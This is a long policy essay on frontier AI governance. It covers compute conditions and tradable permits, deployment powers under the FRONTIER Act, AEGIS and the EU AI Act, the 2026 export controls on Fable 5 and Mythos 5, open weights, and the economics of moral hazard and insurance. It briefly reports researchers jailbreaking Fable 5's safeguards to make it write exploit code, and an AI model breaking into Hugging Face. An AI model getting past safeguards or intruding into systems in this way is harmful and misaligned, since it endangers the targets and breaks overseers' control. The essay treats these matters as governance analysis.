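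None of these measures makes access to compute depend on a developer's safety standards. Under all of them, an American developer could rent as many chips as it liked and a Chinese one would need a licence above the threshold, regardless of how careful either was. The November rule contains much of what a safety condition would need, including a threshold, customer checks and duties that continue after a chip is sold. But while a supplier can look up where a company has its headquarters, it has no comparable way to check whether a model is safe. Congress would probably also have to pass a new law to cover American developers that rent from American data centres, since export law doesn't deal with domestic rentals.

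### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

A private company could set a safety condition without any new law by writing it into a contract. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that SpaceX had something like this, just after Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX also owns the company that makes Grok, a competitor to Anthropic's Claude. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post on X in which Musk reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

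Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, could not establish whether the contract gives SpaceX this right, and found no mention of it in the press release. SpaceX's filing for its own share sale described a different exit, which let either company leave with 90 days' notice. Otherwise, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Musk then called the deal a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the chips back if compute became scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

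The companies later enlarged the deal and postponed the date when either could start to leave it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared their filings and found that neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After that, the 90-day clause applies as before. SpaceX had told the US financial regulator in June that either party could use the clause "without adverse contractual consequences".

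The right to reclaim compute, if it exists, would make a poor safety condition because "harm humanity" has no agreed meaning. The phrase would presumably cover helping someone build a biological weapon, but some people would also apply it to putting millions out of work, so Anthropic could not know in advance what it had to avoid. A usable trigger would be something an outsider could confirm, such as starting a training run above the threshold without an attestation or failing to report a stolen model within three days.

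Willison assumes that Musk himself would decide whether the trigger had been met. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal, but changed his mind after spending time with its senior staff. Even a more consistent judge in his position would have a conflict of interest, since SpaceX could use the reclaimed chips to train Grok while Anthropic, its competitor, struggled to serve customers. A regulator or an independent panel should therefore make the decision, and the provider should only carry it out.

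Ninety days' notice is far too long if a model is already attacking computer systems, but it may be too short for a developer that has to move a large service elsewhere. A better contract would let the provider suspend a specific activity immediately in a defined emergency, with an independent review within days, and would require longer notice for other breaches.

Appeals matter because wrongly cutting off a developer's compute would be expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), or about $127 million a day. Losing all its compute could cost Anthropic a large part of that, and would also hurt many businesses that depend on Claude. A developer should at least be able to present evidence and get its chips back quickly if the panel finds in its favour.

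The ordinary exit clause may give SpaceX more influence than the safety clause. From early 2027, SpaceX can take back the chips without giving a safety reason, so Anthropic could lose them no matter how careful it had been. This gives Anthropic an incentive to stay on good terms with SpaceX and find other suppliers, neither of which makes its models safer.

### Tradable compute permits

A yes-or-no condition gives a developer little reason to do better than the minimum, and it does not limit how many approved models the industry trains. Tradable permits could reward developers for exceeding the minimum and also cap the number of models trained. Governments have used such permits to limit pollution. They issue a fixed number, each allowing a certain amount of emissions, and companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to companies that cannot.

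For AI, each permit could cover a fixed amount of compute, adjusted for risk. The provider would check that a customer held enough permits before starting a run, and the regulator would cancel them afterwards. A developer would need:

permits = compute used × risk weight ÷ compute covered by one permit

Suppose a regulator issues 1,000 permits for the year, each covering 10²⁴ FLOP at a risk weight of 1. One developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with a weight of 1 and needs 500 permits. Another plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a riskier model with a weight of 2, so it needs 600. Together they need 1,100 permits, so they cannot both go ahead as planned.

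If permits cost $2 million each, the second developer could save $300 million on permits by adding safeguards that reduced its weight from 2 to 1.5, since it would need 450 permits instead of 600. Both runs would then fit under the limit. Developers would have a financial reason to take more care, and the fixed supply of permits would limit their total activity.

Compute permits differ from pollution permits because the danger from a model may rise faster than the compute used to train it, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it. If risk grew with the square of compute, one run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be ten times as dangerous as ten separate runs of 10²⁶, though both would need the same number of permits. Trading could then increase the danger by letting the richest developer collect permits for one very large model. The regulator could require more permits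 per FLOP for larger runs, or cap the size of a run regardless of how many permits the developer holds.

Permits would also need a minimum safety standard, since otherwise a developer could pay to train a very dangerous model. The scheme would depend heavily on the risk weights, which have the same weaknesses as the scores used to set a safety buffer. A developer that halved its weight without halving its risk would get twice as much compute for the same money.

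### Evasion and conflicts of interest

Some of the most capable developers, including Google and SpaceX, own their data centres, so no outside provider can refuse them compute. According to Infobae, Anthropic has begun its own data-centre programme, in which partners arrange the sites and power and rent it the capacity. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply compute to themselves. The rules would then formally cover these companies, but employees would have to report and restrict their own employer, so a regulator would need to inspect the companies directly.

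A regulator could also act earlier, when developers buy chips. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia will no longer supply buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, and a safety condition could work in a similar way. But the leading developers are turning to other suppliers and designing their own chips. JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia accounts for 39% of the computing deals they have lined up, compared with over 80% between 2023 and 2025. A condition on chip sales would therefore have to cover several designers, including Google, which would again be checking itself.

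Developers might also stay under a threshold by splitting a run between providers. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, a customer could use 6 × 10²⁵ with each of two companies, and neither would see that the total exceeded the limit. Criminals split bank deposits in the same way to avoid automatic reports. If providers sent their records in a common format to one regulator, it could add them up and detect the split. The November rule already counts data centres that share work as one, and it covers customers who train models on behalf of restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

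Splitting a single run has technical drawbacks, because the chips must exchange data constantly and do this best when they are close together. But frontier developers already divide their overall work between providers for ordinary business reasons. Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. A cut-off by one of them would slow it down but not stop it, so a ban would need to bind all of them.

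Foreign data centres are harder to control. The United States can impose conditions on many of them because they use American chips, but enforcement is slow. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A developer could train several models in that time. A country with its own chips could ignore an American condition, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international agreement essential.

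More efficient training would weaken any fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, after three years a developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that had once required 8 × 10²⁶. Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but eventually it would cover small companies and universities. Heim and colleagues expect new capabilities to appear first in models that need a lot of compute. If so, a condition would apply to the first developer to reach a dangerous ability but not to those that reached it later with less compute. The delay between them could still give governments time to prepare, perhaps a year or two if compute needs halved yearly.

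The condition would also be weak against a model that has already escaped, because someone who steals a trained model does not need to repeat the training and can run a few copies on far fewer chips than training required. Securing models is therefore as important a job for providers as enforcing the condition. Heim and colleagues think that good current security practice stops most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not skilled government hackers.

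Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and compete with it, so they might enforce a condition too leniently or too harshly. Their contracts could also limit enforcement. According to Infobae, Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are mostly impossible to cancel except for serious, uncorrected breaches. Unless a contract or a law makes a safety failure count as such a breach, a provider that cancelled over one could face a claim for damages. A legal order from a regulator would protect providers from such claims and compel them to act even if they were unwilling.

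The condition raises fewer privacy problems if it covers only frontier developers, because there are few of them, they are companies rather than individuals, and providers already hold most of the necessary records for billing. But detailed readings from the chips can reveal something about how a developer trains its models, and the provider collecting them may be a competitor. Heim and colleagues would therefore have providers keep most records to themselves and give them to officials only when the law requires it. To protect developers, the law would also have to prevent any of the provider's staff who build competing models from seeing those records.

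## Conditions on deployment

Withholding compute works best before a model is trained. After that, what matters is who may use the model and who can stop them. The laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026 rely on five powers that people often confuse. The powers differ in who bears the burden of proof and in what happens if a deadline passes without a decision.

| Power | What it means | Who must prove what | If the deadline passes |
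|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | The developer discloses facts about its models or accidents | Nobody has to prove that the model is safe or dangerous | The developer may owe a fine, and the model stays in use |
| Duty to be tested | An outsider examines the model | The developer must allow the test but need not pass it | The release usually goes ahead |
| Prior approval | Release is illegal without permission | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | The model stays off the market |
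| Power to pause or recall | An official or a court can stop the model's use | The government must show that the model is dangerous | The model stays on the market or returns to it |
| Restriction to selected users | Only listed or vetted users get access | Users, or the developer for them, must show that they qualify | Everyone else stays locked out |

The entry in the last column determines who gains from delay. A developer that needs approval loses sales every day it fails to answer the regulator's questions, so it has a reason to answer quickly. If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer can keep selling it while delaying its answers.

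### Reports and tests

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act mostly impose reporting duties. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. They can also face penalties if they break their published commitments, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. New York's law requires incident reports within 72 hours. The state's legislature had also voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. Under both laws, the developer still decides whether to release a model. It also writes its own commitments, which gives it a reason to keep them vague.

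Federal testing is voluntary. By May 2026 all five leading American developers had agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, early access to their models. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. An executive order in June called for a framework under which developers could share models with the government up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised this framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

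Some proposals would go further and set up regular outside testing, but without letting the tester block a release. According to LawAI, the Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have CAISI run a system of independent auditors. In July its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require the largest developers to hire a licensed auditor. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that the bill would not require the department to act.

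Separating testing from the release decision has some advantages. Evaluators who cannot stop a release are less worth lobbying, and developers may be more willing to show them problems. Even so, CAISI has not been free of politics. Tom's Hardware reports that one director lost the job after four days, while White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic.

The auditors would also need a standard. Under the FRONTIER Act's standard, protection against catastrophe is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The model in the earlier example has an expected loss of $1 billion, and a $300 million safeguard would remove the risk. If the model would bring $50 billion of benefits, it would pass easily even without the safeguard. A better standard would also ask whether the developer had taken every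 precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented.

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside assessment, and a board committee to oversee the results. These four points set no date for the assessment and no penalty for skipping it, and they do not make release depend on the result.

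### Who could stop a model

None of these American laws and bills requires prior approval for every frontier model. But the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if he finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.

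The Secretary could issue a provisional order before proving the case for it. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and the developer would have 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to show at the hearing that adequate evidence supported the order, and decide within 30 days of the request. No court could review the order during this period, except on constitutional claims. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, so the Secretary would have to replace it by then with a final order, which would last 90 days and which he could renew if he made a new finding.

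Missing the 45-day deadline could put a dangerous model back on the market and leave the government unable to stop it on the evidence it already had. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, and he cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. The bill also bars every other federal official, including the President, from stopping a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

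A developer that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. That is less than a tenth of Anthropic's daily revenue, so the fine alone might not persuade the company to stop selling an important model. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations probably would.

Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, which it showed to some congressional offices in the autumn of 2026, uses similar thresholds but a different procedure. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of this kind within 72 hours. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*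 adds that developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill would not let the government act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or against AI-powered fraud. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* focuses on procedure, arguing that the government should take a model down first and debate it afterwards, because some AI disasters cannot be undone. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replies that the thresholds came from California law and that courts should guard against abuse of such a substantial power. He also accepts that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses that power.

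Whether to take a model down before a judge rules depends on how bad the disaster could be. Suppose that taking it down costs its developer and customers $50 million a day while the judge considers the case. Acting first is then worthwhile only if the daily chance of disaster is above 5% for a $1 billion loss, or one in 20,000 for a $1 trillion loss. Requiring a court ruling first is therefore reasonable for harms near the AEGIS threshold but hard to defend for the largest ones. The FRONTIER Act handles the largest harms better, although it does not specify how likely a disaster has to be to count as a "material" risk.

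Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the developer and make binding any commitments the developer offers. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began. The Commission must make the case for acting, and the article sets no deadline for a decision, so a model stays available until the Commission decides.

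A developer that disobeys the European rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $32.6 billion, twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, the maximum would be about $980 million. The FRONTIER Act's maximum daily fine would take 98 days to reach that sum. The European rules cover more kinds of harm, including violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

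### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government stopped two frontier models in June 2026 without using any of these procedures. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and those it employed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

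The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

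Both were novel uses of the law. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than the numbers or code that make it up, as controlled technology. Under the letter, remote use of a model also counted as an export, which contradicted the department's earlier advice on cloud services. Nobody had previously used a country-specific rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

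The department often sends private letters like this one to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

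The evidence behind the letter is still in dispute. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that every one could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it published the list of models it compared. Kessler said the department had relied on the government's own risk assessment, and he did not describe its contents to Congress.

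On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on future releases. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations or if circumstances changed, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

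For 18 days, a power designed to control exports worked as a recall, and then as a requirement for prior approval and a restriction to selected users. The developer needed the government's approval to restore access to its models, but there was no published standard to meet and no deadline for the government to respond. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but argued that it should do so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

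The episode also put pressure on companies to comply with the voluntary system. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June executive order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. A developer that expects a sudden shutdown has good reason to share its model early, but it also has a reason to please the officials who could order the shutdown, whether or not this makes the model safer.

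Neither bill would clearly prevent a repeat. Cimino says that AEGIS would leave export controls in place. The Commerce Department administers those controls and is the only agency the bill allows to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other federal action against a model could be enforced if the action rested substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter relied on the danger of foreign intelligence services getting the technology, which the department could argue is a different ground.

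### Limits that developers set themselves

Anthropic had already restricted a model voluntarily. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. The partners could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. About two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters added for general use.

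A head start like this is useful only if defenders can repair their systems faster than competitors can build equivalent models. Its value also depends on how far ahead the restricted model is. An outside review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but left it unclear how much better the model was at finding them.

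On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic decides when the filters have improved enough. It loses sales to any competitor that does not pause, so the policy may be hard to maintain.

Outsiders could hold Anthropic to the pause more easily if it published a target for the filters. Besides a block rate, a useful target would include how quickly the company detects and bans people who keep trying, and how many harmless requests it blocks by mistake. Repeated attempts matter because if a filter stops a technique 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

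Anthropic has proposed judging a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Governments could use the same criteria to decide when to recall a model. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique were accurate, it added little to what attackers could already do, and a better filter might have been enough without a recall.

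### Internal use before release

Conditions on public release do not cover internal use. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported a break-in by an AI model. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the model's developer published its own account five days later. The paper treats the case as evidence that the most capable models are running inside the companies that build them.

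Both the FRONTIER Act and AEGIS would let the government halt internal use. Mowshowitz considers this a big improvement over earlier rules, but objects that incidents like the Hugging Face one would fall far below the thresholds. He may be too pessimistic about the power to halt use, because under the bills that power depends on what harm a model could foreseeably cause, and a model that has broken into one company might be able to do much worse elsewhere. Still, a judge or hearing officer could easily disagree.

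A government also has to know about an internal model before it can stop it. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill gives officials no power to demand documents and employees no protection if they report a problem. Without that power and protection, officials might be able to use the pause power mainly against developers that had reported their own incidents.

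Prior approval is difficult to apply here because internal use has no obvious starting date. Developers have to run a model to test it, and they may start using it for real work during training. A clearer trigger would be a change in the model's access, such as permission to write to the company's code or connect to the internet. Another option is a waiting period. Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into further capabilities.

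### Open weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. Some developers instead let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Once thousands of people have copies of a model, its developer cannot take them back, even if it stops offering the download.

The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with copies by having an emergency order also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs. The order would bind the developer, related companies, and anyone who knew of it and worked with them. But someone who had downloaded the weights months earlier and worked alone would fall outside the order, and a foreign user could ignore it anyway.

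For open weights, the important decision comes before release. The bill treats publishing the weights as a significant change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, but it does not require the developer to get approval first. The case for prior approval is strongest here, because a regulator can later reverse a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken release. A regulator could require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights, which would give people time to find dangerous uses while the developer can still switch it off.

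A rule like this would hurt researchers and small companies that depend on free models, and it would not bind developers in other countries. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 on the flaws in the Amazon report, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so an American recall would not have applied to it.

### When a safe model becomes dangerous

Even a careful decision to release a model can go out of date quickly. Anthropic, the American and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and the export-control letter arrived three days after the release. Users also combine models with other software, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a system's abilities increasingly depend on these additions and on the compute used to run it, as well as on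 the original model.

An approval should therefore cover a model together with its safeguards, tools and users, and it should end when any of these changes substantially. A chatbot that can only answer questions might pass, while the same model with control of a laboratory would need another assessment. The FRONTIER Act moves in this direction by requiring a new assessment when a developer adds a feature or a new way of retraining the model that affects catastrophic risk. The Secretary could also use an emergency order under the Act to ban one use, or to allow the model only with a particular safeguard, without disconnecting every customer.

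Other dangers come from how customers use a model, and the developer may be unable to see them. A criminal could split a harmful project into requests that look harmless, and perhaps spread them across several models. No test of a single model before release would reveal this. The government would need incident reports from several developers and the power to act after release, alongside ordinary law enforcement against the criminal.

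### Whether conditions protect the leading companies

A common objection to these conditions is that they would entrench the leading companies. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing, audits and legal work cost $50 million for each model, they would take 0.5% of a $10 billion budget but 25% of a $200 million one. Waiting for approval is also harder for a company with a single model and little cash than for Google.

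The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating large companies directly because any technical definition of a dangerous model soon becomes obsolete. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. Newcomers would then be exempt until they were large enough to afford compliance.

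An exemption for small companies fails if one of them can build a dangerous model, which becomes more likely as training gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act sensibly applies its pause power and basic reporting duties to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever their revenue. Its most expensive audits apply only to companies with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies are that large. The Act's main weakness is that officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it.

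Critics also suspect that the leading companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and AEGIS would override some state laws on AI safety. The parts of AEGIS that seem to favour Anthropic most, such as its high thresholds and the developer's freedom to choose its evaluator, would help any developer the bill covers. These provisions are good reasons to think the bill is too weak, but they do not show that it would keep competitors out.

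Restricting a model to selected users may entrench large companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are Glasswing partners, so they can use a powerful security tool that smaller software companies cannot buy. There is good reason to include them, because billions of people depend on their software and benefit when the companies fix its flaws. But early access could also help them build better products. Whoever selects the users should publish the criteria, let smaller companies apply, and set a date when the restriction ends unless somebody justifies extending it.

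## Moral hazard: what it is, how large it is, and what has been measured

A developer that has met every condition for compute and release still decides how much extra care to take and how many more models to train. Insurance and backstops can influence both decisions through moral hazard. The size of the effect depends on how much the developer could lose without them and whether the price of its cover changes with its behaviour.

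### Where the term comes from

Insurers in the nineteenth century used "moral hazard" for customers they suspected of fraud or carelessness. The economist Kenneth Arrow brought the term into modern economics in a 1963 article on medical care, where he noted that people with health insurance tend to demand more treatment. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that this was not immoral. A patient who pays only a tenth of the bill will sensibly buy some treatment that he would refuse at the full price.

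In 1979 Steven Shavell used "moral hazard" to mean the tendency of insurance to change a person's motive to prevent a loss, which is the meaning that matters for AI. He studied two partial remedies. The insurer can leave part of the loss with the customer, or it can observe how careful the customer is and set the terms accordingly.

Moral hazard can occur without anyone being reckless. A developer might only drop a round of testing that no longer saves more money than it costs.

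### Similar problems with different causes

If insured developers have more accidents than uninsured ones, insurance may have made them careless (moral hazard), or careless developers may have been more likely to buy it (adverse selection). A law requiring every developer to buy the same cover would end adverse selection, because nobody could opt out, but it would not by itself reduce moral hazard.

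Liability also deters a company less if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It arises even without insurance, and it affects small companies as well as frontier developers. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) describes how small owners of underground fuel tanks escape their liabilities by declaring bankruptcy, which weakens the threat of a fine after a leak. Trout finds strong evidence of the same effect in studies of other environmental damage.

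In theory, having few assets could also make a company more careful. T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that if an accident bankrupts a company, it would have lost the money it spent on care to its victims anyway, which lowers the expected cost of care. But this effect is very small for rare disasters. If a developer spends $500 million on care and still has a 1% chance of a bankrupting accident, the expected saving is only $5 million.

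Insurance can make a judgment-proof company more careful, because the company has to pay the premium even if it could never pay the claim. Charity hazard is the opposite effect, where a company takes less care because it expects protection nobody has promised, such as a bailout.

### How much care a developer would choose

Let *s* be the amount a developer spends on care and *p*(*s*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *s* rises. The accident would do harm *H*. The developer has assets *A*, and an insurer or a government covers the amount *I*. The developer's own loss is then

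*R* = min(*A*, max(*H* − *I*, 0))

In words, the developer pays whatever harm the cover does not, until it has nothing left. Its total expected cost is *s* + *p*(*s*) × *R*. It gains from spending another dollar on care as long as that dollar cuts its expected loss by more than a dollar, so it stops when

−*p*′(*s*) × *R* = 1

Here −*p*′(*s*) is the fall in the chance of an accident for each extra dollar of care. Society suffers the whole harm, whoever pays for it, and so would want the developer to continue until

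−*p*′(*s*) × *H* = 1

Each extra dollar spent on care usually achieves less than the one before, so a developer with a smaller *R* stops spending sooner. Limited assets alone can keep *R* below *H*, which is called the judgment-proof problem. If cover then reduces *R* further, the additional drop in care is moral hazard.

A flat premium does not appear in these conditions because the developer pays the same amount however careful it is. A premium that tracks care is different. If the insurer can observe *s* and charges its expected payout, *p*(*s*) × *I*, the developer saves on its premium as well as on its own loss and continues until

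−*p*′(*s*) × (*R* + *I*) = 1

Once *I* reaches *H* − *A*, the sum *R* + *I* equals *H*, and the developer takes exactly as much care as society wants. The cover therefore only has to match the part of the harm that the developer could not pay.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is worth $1.8 billion to its developer, and the same to society, before counting accidents or the cost of care. It could cause a disaster that does $100 billion of harm, and the developer has $20 billion in assets. The chance of disaster is 2%, or 1% if the developer spends $0.5 billion on care. The table gives the expected value of the project in billions of dollars.

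| Point of view | Careless | Careful | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | −0.2 | +0.3 | Train carefully |
| Developer without insurance | 1.4 | 1.1 | Train carelessly |
| Developer with a free backstop above $10 billion | 1.6 | 1.2 | Train carelessly |
| Developer with full cover at a flat $1 billion premium | 0.8 | 0.3 | Train carelessly |
| Developer with full cover at a risk-priced premium | −0.2 | +0.3 | Train carefully |

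Without insurance, the careless developer has a 2% chance of losing $20 billion, an expected loss of $0.4 billion, which leaves it with $1.4 billion. Taking care would cost $0.5 billion and reduce that expected loss by only $0.2 billion. If the developer is fully insured at a premium that reflects its risk, it pays $2 billion if it is careless and $1 billion if it is careful, so its figures match society's.

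The insurer would lose money on the flat premium of $1 billion. That covers a careful developer's expected claims, but this developer has no reason to be careful, so the insurer would pay out $2 billion on average. If the insurer raised the flat premium to $2 billion, the project would be worth −$0.2 billion to a careless developer and −$0.7 billion to a careful one. The developer would give up the project, and society would lose the $0.3 billion it could have been worth.

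In this case, the free backstop changes which models the developer finds worth training, but not how careful the developer is, because it was already careless. Suppose the developer could also train a second model, worth only $0.3 billion, with the same 2% chance of a $100 billion disaster. Training it would cost society an expected $1.7 billion. Without the backstop, an uninsured developer would expect to lose $0.1 billion, so it would not train the model. The backstop cuts the developer's expected loss from an accident from $0.4 billion to $0.2 billion, so training the model would bring it an expected gain of $0.1 billion.

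If the insurer charges for each model separately, the developer would lose money on the second model with either kind of paid cover, $0.7 billion at a flat $1 billion premium and $1.7 billion at a risk-priced one. But if the insurer charged one flat premium for the whole company, the second model would not raise the premium, and the developer would train it too.

#### Cheaper safeguards

Halving the chance of disaster is worth $1 billion to society, $200 million to the developer without a backstop and $100 million to the developer with one. The developer would therefore skip the $500 million safeguard with or without a backstop. If the same safeguard cost $150 million, the developer would buy it only without a backstop.

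Under the backstop, the developer undervalues the safeguard by $900 million, of which $800 million is due to its limited assets and $100 million to moral hazard. A developer with $100 billion to lose would value the safeguard at the full $1 billion without a backstop and at $100 million with one, so the whole $900 million would be moral hazard. A free backstop therefore reduces care most at companies that could have paid for the harm themselves.

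#### Partial cover

Now suppose the developer has $50 billion of cover. After a $100 billion disaster, it would still owe $50 billion, more than it has, so its own loss would stay at $20 billion. The cover therefore doesn't weaken its incentive to prevent a disaster of this size, and victims receive $70 billion instead of $20 billion. Trout writes that higher coverage limits create more potential moral hazard, but in this example they do so only above $80 billion, where the developer's own loss starts to fall.

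A developer could pay for a smaller accident, such as one costing $10 billion, but a policy that paid from the first dollar would take over the whole cost. A policy that paid only above $20 billion would leave that cost with the developer and still help the victims of the larger disaster.

With a risk-priced premium, $50 billion of cover would be enough to make the developer careful. It would have $70 billion at stake in total, so halving the risk would save it $0.7 billion and cost $0.5 billion. The developer would need at least $30 billion of cover for care to be worthwhile. Trout thinks even the most heavily insured companies have only about $20 billion in total, and with that much cover the developer would still be better off careless.

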